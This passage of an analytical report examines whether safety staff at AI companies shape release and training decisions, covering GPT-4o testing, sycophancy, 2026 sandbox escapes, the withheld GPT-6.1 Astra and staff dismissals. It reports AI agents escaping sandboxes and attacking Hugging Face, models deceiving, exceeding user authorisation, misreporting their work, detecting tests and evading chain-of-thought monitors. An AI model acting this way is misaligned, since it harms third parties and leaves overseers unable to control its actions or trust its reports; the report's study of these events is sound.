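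Virtue AI had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government's standards institute. When its founders joined Meta, other developers lost an independent supplier. A company can unintentionally weaken outside scrutiny just by recruiting good people.

### Safety in every team, or nobody who sees the whole

Companies have a reasonable argument for absorbing these teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Chen's case for giving safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In the interview studies, ethics staff had more effect when teams consulted them before building something, which supports his point about timing. A separate team can also become a place where engineers send problems they would rather not think about.

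Critics worry about risks that no single team would catch. For example, a cyber team might rate a model below its threshold because the model can find serious security flaws but needs someone to direct each step. Another team might find that the same model can plan and work alone for two days, which is below its own threshold for self-improvement. With both abilities, the model may be able to run a hacking campaign without supervision. Even if each team applied its rule correctly, the company would miss the danger unless somebody read both reports and had the authority to order a joint test.

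A central team doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this. In 2025, when no one disputed that OpenAI still had a Preparedness team, a former employee told a reporter that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This work can also continue after a team is absorbed, because a head of safety or an advisory group can read reports from every team. But absorption changes who safety staff answer to. Someone whose manager also has to deliver the next model may find it harder to recommend a delay, even if that manager cares about safety.

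Job records would help show whether a company has spread its safety work or ended it. Suppose a company moves 40 safety specialists into product teams. If 36 still spend most of their time on safety a year later, the company has spread the work, but if only 10 do, it has mostly ended it, whatever their job titles. The check has to come months after the move, as Microsoft's case shows. Its account of a team evolving into the product groups was at least plausible in October 2022, but by March 2023 the central group was gone.

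Decision records would matter more, because an investigator could use them to compare how often safety findings changed a launch before and after the move, and whether those findings arrived earlier. She could also ask for the single document that brings together a model's risks, and for the name of the person who can hold the release because of it. If nobody can produce that document, the critics are right about that company. The loss of a separate team matters much less if the document exists and leaders have acted on it against their commercial interest.

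### Why closures make news

Journalists can easily report the closure of a safety team because there is a date, a decision and often a departing leader willing to explain what went wrong. A successful team's only visible result is an uneventful launch, and the team has reason to keep quiet about the flaws it fixed because competitors would like to know about them. Because companies publicise new teams and journalists cover closures, the years in between, when any influence would have occurred, are the least documented.

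Many articles reported that OpenAI had shut the team, but most relied on a single newspaper's sources and so did not confirm it independently. Constantin admits in an update that The Next Web had not sought OpenAI's comment before publishing, and Engadget apologised for inaccurate information. Calcalist repeated the Financial Times report without the denial. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), records the closure as fact.

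Lists of closures also leave out the teams that survived, which weakens them as evidence. Eight troubled teams at four companies would be most of the total if those companies had ever had ten such teams, but a small share if they had had a hundred. Nobody seems to have counted how many there were. A fair sample would start from every safety team that existed in a given year, including those that never appeared in the news, and follow what each one recommended.

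## Release and training decisions where safety findings were followed or overridden

Particular decisions are better evidence of whether a company's leaders listen to its safety team than the team's closure, which doesn't show whether they had been listening. In each of these decisions, safety staff had a finding or wanted more time to look for one, and leaders had to choose between that and the company's plans. OpenAI has faced this choice in public several times since 2024, and Anthropic and Meta have described cases of their own. Most of the decisions that favored the safety staff came after July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company, so it is hard to tell how much the staff influenced those decisions and how much the attack did.

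### A week or so to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Its preparedness team first had to test the model for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that the team had about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) that the team had nine days and some staff worked 20 hours a day. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

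Nobody has shown that leaders ignored a test result. Seetharaman reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than the company's standards allowed. But in its report on the tests, published that August, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for the other dangers it tracked, and its rules permitted release at medium risk. The complaint is about how little time the testers had. If leaders have already fixed the launch date, only a very clear warning is likely to change it. A team with a week to work is less likely to produce such a warning, so leaders may never have to overrule the team.

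The testers changed nothing about the launch on 13 May. They may have had more effect on GPT-4o's new voice feature, which OpenAI postponed by a month that June. The company said it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content, but also that it was preparing its servers for millions of users, which is a commercial reason. OpenAI moved more slowly with GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, after months of work that made it both safer and more useful.

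### The flattering ChatGPT update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

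The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the users' approval, and OpenAI launched the update. The rollout finished on 25 April. Users soon posted absurd examples of its flattery, and by 28 April the company was restoring the old version. It has since called the launch the wrong decision.

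Leaders overrode their testers in April, and the public reaction explains the later reversal better than anything the testers had told them. But in May OpenAI also changed its rules, saying it would now treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if user ratings were good and the only evidence was the testers' judgement. The new rule could help testers stop a launch in a future dispute.

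### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software. The models found a software flaw that let them reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

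OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models that its employees were using and on its main reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

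OpenAI's safety staff had not given leaders a warning about these agents to accept or reject. The victim found the break-in, and any company in OpenAI's position would have had to respond.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in August

OpenAI stopped work in stages, beginning with research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then went through the jobs one by one, moving safety and alignment research to new, more secure environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run had to wait for evidence from smaller runs. A second pause followed in September.

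| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | From just after the incident; many Astra jobs were still stopped on 18 August | Jobs that met the new security rules |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
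| Reinforcement learning on frontier models, and their use inside the company | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Models already on sale, and agents testing OpenAI's own defences |

The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or 7% of a year. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost is hard to see from outside, because a company can still use its chips during a pause to serve customers or run smaller experiments. OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to look for holes in its own security.

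Outside pressure can explain why OpenAI slowed down in August, but it explains the details less well. Nobody outside the company is known to have demanded that it hold its largest run or wait for results from smaller ones before starting it. Those conditions look like the work of people who study how models behave. The public attack probably made OpenAI slow down, and its safety and security staff probably had a large say in how. That influence doesn't mean they could stop a run without outside pressure.

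The slowdown had less effect on what customers received. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The run is very unlikely to have produced Astra in those six days, so the long hold probably delayed a later model more than it delayed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its safety framework.

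On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was narrower than OpenAI's because Anthropic's other training continued.

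The Anthropic case is slightly stronger evidence that insiders have influence, because the company announced the breaches itself. However, it did so two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in, when every developer had reason to check its old tests before a journalist or a victim did.

### The September pause

A much smaller event set off OpenAI's second pause. On 20 September, a model training in an environment that was supposed to have no internet used a configuration error to get limited access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then stopped all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October.

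After July, OpenAI reduced the connections between its training environments and the outside world, but kept a few services connected for logging, measurement and checking identities. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and Business Standard reports that they found flaws in almost every one of those services. OpenAI didn't find any route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It patched the flaws and resumed training with no internet access, and it intends to keep training that way until it trusts its safeguards.

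Outsiders have only partly confirmed this. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had already been training for three weeks when it announced the restart on 23 October and told the public why it thought this was safe.

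The evidence that staff influenced the decision is stronger here than in August. The escape did little known damage, no victim had complained in public, and a company that cared only about appearances could have fixed the configuration error and carried on with its other runs. The order of events also supports this, because the pause began on 20 September and OpenAI told The New York Times in the following days that its agents had targeted American government websites, judging by the dates in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

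Yet OpenAI must have known that such stories were coming, since it was reviewing months of its agents' activity and would eventually notify more than 100 organisations. Altman had also publicly supported slower AI development that month, which would have made it awkward for him to keep training after another escape. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen expected public promises to work in roughly this way. So safety staff, a chief executive's earlier words and fear of the press can all contribute to the same decision, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

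Training without internet access may outlast the pause. It applies to every frontier run and presumably makes some skills harder to teach, such as using live websites, so it is a change at level 4 of the five-level scale (what is trained and how fast). OpenAI can easily reverse it, because the company decides when its safeguards are good enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the October launch

Withholding a finished model is usually harder for a company than pausing a training run, because a pause delays a product that customers haven't seen yet. Meta says it has withheld a finished model. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. The delay may have been real and costly, but it also supported his argument. To check his account, an outsider would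 need the original launch date, the finding behind the delay, and some evidence that the model was otherwise ready.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its own decision two weeks later. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, hours after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

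Internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also exceeded what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some cases turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

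An agent asked to update a customer list might find that it doesn't have permission to open the file. A lazy agent would give up, while an overeager one would look for another way in. Training that rewards finishing tasks discourages giving up, but it can also encourage agents to get around restrictions unless it penalises that. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing tasks, which OpenAI counted as progress against "model laziness".

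OpenAI withheld the model that followed GPT-6 Astra partly because it didn't stay within its limits. The company had seemed to be solving this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built after the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, strayed 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

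The withdrawal came at a bad time for OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its developer conference, and Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also disputes the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, arguing that many people who build AI sincerely fear it and that investors had begun to react badly to talk of danger.

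Commercial interests or outside pressure could instead explain why OpenAI held the model back. A customer can't give much work to an agent that misreports what it has done, so a sensible product manager might have made the same decision without any help from a safety team. As for outside pressure, a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general had also gone to court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, though Asianet Newsable says the request covered the release of new models. Nobody had yet ordered OpenAI to withhold anything, but launching a model that it had found deceptive in its own tests would have been very risky that week.

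Even so, this decision is the best candidate so far for passing the test. The finding came from the company's own testing of a model that outsiders couldn't use, and it took priority over a launch that leaders had already planned. Jain explained the decision in public, which suggests that her team's results drove it, although a head of safety would probably have explained it in any case.

In April 2025, as in this case, testers disliked something about a model that was doing well by other measures, but OpenAI launched the earlier model and withheld the later one. By 2026 the testers had measurements rather than only a feeling, and the company had a rule that deception could block a launch. The faults were also more dangerous, since an agent that exceeds its permissions can do more harm than a chatbot that flatters people. OpenAI's agents were under intense public scrutiny, too. Any one of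 these differences might explain why OpenAI withheld the later model, so the comparison can't show that safety staff had become more powerful within the company.

### What became of the withheld model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was nearly two months after the withdrawal. The delay to customers was shorter, at 17 to 47 days, because the earlier model was not due until October.

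The new model is probably closely related to the old one. Jain had said that OpenAI would look for the cause of the faults, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. That would count as a fix to a model (level 1 on the scale) and a change in release timing (level 2).

It is less clear whether the fix worked. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra might still be far more honest than the withheld model, but OpenAI's headline comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI repaired.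 Scores for all three versions on the same tests would show whether the fix worked.

The same card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may mean safety is getting worse, because tests become less reliable as models learn to detect them. He also credits OpenAI with reporting such results plainly.

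GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards and more monitoring because of that rating. That autumn, the company had made its models safer in some ways and released a more capable one, days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Someone who cares most about the harm done by each release could call this a success because users never got the worse version, but it would give little comfort to anyone who thinks OpenAI shouldn't be building such systems at this speed.

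The withdrawal changed timing. The pauses slowed training for a few weeks and, through the internet ban, changed the conditions under which OpenAI trains. None of these decisions changed what the company is trying to build or how it makes money. They would look more important if, after the hearings and lawsuits were over, OpenAI kept withholding models that failed the same tests.

### Whether OpenAI should decide alone

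Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to make it. He criticizes the company for repeatedly failing to contain its own models and for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. But his main objection would apply to any developer. Having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, so he thinks it is "negligent and naive" to let a private company judge whether each new one is safe enough to release. He wants governments to be able to assess models and make that decision.

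He also points out that the model already on sale was hardly safe. On the day of the withdrawal, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the behaviour worrying, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. The same model had scored a perfect 0% on OpenAI's own test of staying within scope. The two tests measured different things, so it is useful to have more than one tester.

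The best reply to Jackson is that people inside the company would have to make most of these judgements even if a regulator existed. They had GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone else and knew how it had behaved during training. A government assessor would have depended on them for access. Approval before release would also have come too late for the worst events of 2026, because the Hugging Face attack and the September escape both involved models that were still in testing or training. A government can also be more permissive than a company. Trump had just refused to support a slowdown that Altman and Amodei were both asking for.

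This is a strong argument for keeping safety staff inside companies and for having outsiders check training as well as releases, but it doesn't show that a company's approval should be enough for a release. If a release needed the consent of both the developer and a regulator, OpenAI could still have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. The regulator would matter for models that a company wants to release, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The people judging that model's remaining faults worked for a company whose rival was days away from a share sale.

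Jackson's point about competitors is harder to answer from inside any one company. Anthropic might use a delay at OpenAI to win customers, and he thinks Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which trail the leaders, have an even stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. OpenAI's safety staff can't do anything about that, however much their own leaders listen to them.

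## What happened when staff objected, resigned or organised

A safety team that persuades its own leaders still has no power over their competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people, many of them employees of rival AI companies, tried to address this by signing a letter about slowing the whole industry. Employees had protested together before, at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2024, and others have objected or resigned alone. An employee acting alone can choose when to speak and what to say, but the company risks losing only one person. A group can threaten a greater loss, but it often has to make its request mild enough for everyone to sign.

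### Leaving alone

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safeguards at leading AI companies had publicly quit within one week of February. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, warned that the world was in peril and left to study poetry. He made no specific demand that Anthropic could grant or refuse. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT and proposed other ways to pay for free access. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements and continued the tests.

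The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who worked on product policy and had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI cited an allegation about her conduct towards a colleague. She denied it, and no public evidence settles who is right.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached a far larger audience. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He therefore helped build the models' abilities and was not on a safety team. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the dangers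 carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged researchers at other companies to "call for different conditions" and suggested agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances. He resigned and said he was leaving the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

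The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. There is no sign that the company punished him for it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on or written about chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

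The Wall Street Journal's fullest account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins in the summer, when staff at AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning from people. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. The proposal was a level 4 request on the five-level scale (what is trained and how fast), and it was bold because such designs might produce stronger models.

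On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The company opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three, among other employees, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

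The Journal broke the news on 1 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reprints.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI | The Journal's reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | OpenAI told Korbak it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had opened an executive's email | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, and there was a further breach of trust that it won't describe | The dismissals grew out of the leak inquiry |
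| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their jobs, and Balesni removed sensitive details first | Many of its researchers work productively with outside groups | Korbak used Signal as well as OpenAI's own system, and OpenAI had not approved Signal |
| Wang's access to the email | OpenAI gave it to her for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported her mistake within minutes | Its reply does not mention this | A spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem |
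| Safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe that their safety work cost them their jobs | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | All three had raised concerns about designs that are harder to monitor |

OpenAI has not publicly shown that any of the three gave away a secret, nor has it specified which information they allegedly mishandled. They deny leaking, as does Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. Balesni says investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information on. The three also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but didn't link the dismissals to METR. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says the head of safety told him.

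Nobody has shown that OpenAI acted because of their views, either. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes his warnings about monitoring were the cause, but he had no document to prove it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, thinks the official reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. But a company that had finished a single inquiry might also hold the meetings at the same time, so that nobody could warn the others.

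Both explanations fit the three employees. They knew a lot about the subject of the leaked story, objected to where it might lead, and talked to outsiders. An honest investigator would have questioned them early, and a manager who wanted less criticism would have singled them out too. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other employees it investigated. If some who had never criticised the company had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, retaliation would become much more likely.

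The researchers ended their letter by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI was already committed to the evaluators and signed four of them in November. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed a commitment on monitoring, but it did not announce one. Its reply contained no rules for staff on working with outside groups.

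Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed those colleagues. But the fear would be reasonable whichever account is true, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

Even with generous access, outside evaluators might not see the designs that worried the three. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access close to an employee's and told its employees to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Companies have good reason to guard these designs, but this means outsiders depend on insiders to notice when a new design makes a model harder to monitor.

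### Google and the Pentagon

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned their chief executive to withdraw from it and to promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

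This passes the test of influence better than most cases because no law required the withdrawal and Google wanted the government as a customer. The contract was small for Google, although executives hoped it would lead to larger ones. Staff also changed what the company was willing to sell and to whom, which is at least a modest change at level 5 (goals, ownership or business model).

Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that Google has lifted its limits on military AI and signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. In March 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's classified deal with the Pentagon became public in April.

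The two protests differed in several ways, any one of which might explain their different results. The 2018 petition had several times as many signatures and concerned one contract at one company. By 2026 Google's rivals were competing for military work, and Google had already dropped its written promise, so staff could no longer cite it to their leaders.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

Employees who leave can warn the public only if their contracts let them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, though he thought the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from the promise and wouldn't take their shares.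 OpenAI gave up no product or revenue in doing so, and it was already being criticised over the departures of Sutskever and Leike.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Its 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made four requests of AI companies:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company's risks;
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
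- a culture that tolerates open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued debate. Companies have since moved towards adopting the reporting channels, as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy, but none is known to have accepted all four requests. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to grant, because it would let employees decide when the official channels had failed.

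The same kind of contract drew objections at Google DeepMind two years later. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit over the same work, posted the clause that day. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of current employees then discussed it on an internal platform, and that some posted an emoji that reads "1984". On 30 October an executive told staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. By 3 November Google had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new employees.

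Kirsch had already objected to the clause through a formal disclosure in September, and says that nothing changed. Apart from his having left the company, the difference in October was that the public and his former colleagues knew about the clause. This is about as close to an experiment as these cases come, though Google may have been considering the September complaint when the story broke.

Current staff still have the old clause. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that they want Google to remove it from existing contracts too. One of them thinks the clause frightens people even if a court wouldn't enforce it. Google gave way in nine days on a contract term that Liguori and Kirsch had brought to light, but it continued the military work they had quit over.

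### From a staff letter to Amodei's essay

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the largest known joint statement by employees of competing AI companies about the speed of their own work. The dismissed researchers count 394 OpenAI employees among its signatories and credit Wang with coining "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up.

The signatories asked for fairly little. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports their argument that industry, governments and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to do so alone. Signing did not require anyone to stop work or threaten to leave. It was also less daring because the signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, so Anthropic employees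 who signed were agreeing with their own leadership.

Two months later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with it. Some links in the possible causal chain from the letter through Coxon to the two chief executives have stronger evidence than others.

METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack helped move Coxon, a researcher at an OpenAI competitor, to resign, judging by his own words. He called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times, and quit days later. Korbak, a safety employee at OpenAI, had helped METR with the report and had argued inside the company that METR's investigators weren't getting enough access.

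Only timing links Coxon's resignation to Amodei's change of mind. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the essay repeats much of Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. Amodei gives different reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

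He had also signed the July letter, so Coxon can't have given him the idea. Coxon may have prompted him to publish sooner, or the essay may already have been finished and the resignation only guaranteed it an audience. Dated drafts would show which. Alberto says the timing was impeccable, because Coxon had just brought the subject to wide public attention.

The link between Amodei and Altman is better documented. Altman wrote on the same day that he agreed with Amodei and would match his commitment to embedded evaluators. But he added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, OpenAI's leaders were discussing it before Coxon resigned. The attack on Hugging Face, the training pauses or the signatures of several hundred employees could have started that discussion, but nobody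 has published an account of it.

Coxon's resignation may have worked by making a common private opinion safe to express. He said that executives and senior researchers who spoke in measured terms to the press admitted their fear in private. When people hide a view because they think they are alone in it, a few open statements can bring out many more. In *AI #189*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls what followed a "preference cascade" and includes in it another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. On this account, Coxon changed few minds at the top, but he made it easier for leaders to say what they already thought and harder for them to back away from it.

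Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators desks, badges, computers and permission to publish findings that the company dislikes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which he thinks they need the American government's help with competition law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As Infobae points out, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the evaluators can check what it does but don't slow it down. Outlook India notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who also expressed support, endorsed the whole plan.

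Some slowing followed, including OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. The letter and the resignation might have made both decisions easier, but no document links them to either one. Within three weeks of Altman endorsing pacing, OpenAI had dismissed the woman credited with naming it.

### How strong the record is

In a post of 3 November 2026, Wiblin argued that more people inside and outside AI companies should object loudly when the companies misbehave. He called the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. He said it had worked because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

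The cases above allow a rough check.

| What staff wanted | Level of change | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Google out of Project Maven (2018) | 5, on a small scale | Google left, and later returned to military AI |
| Freedom for former OpenAI staff to criticise it (2024) | None | OpenAI released most of them |
| The four protections in "Right to Warn" (2024) | None | Some reporting channels |
| No advertising in ChatGPT (February 2026) | 5 | Nothing known |
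| No AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (March 2026) | 5 | Google signed a broad Pentagon deal |
| A way to slow the industry (July 2026) | 4 | Leaders' agreement, outside evaluators and some short delays |
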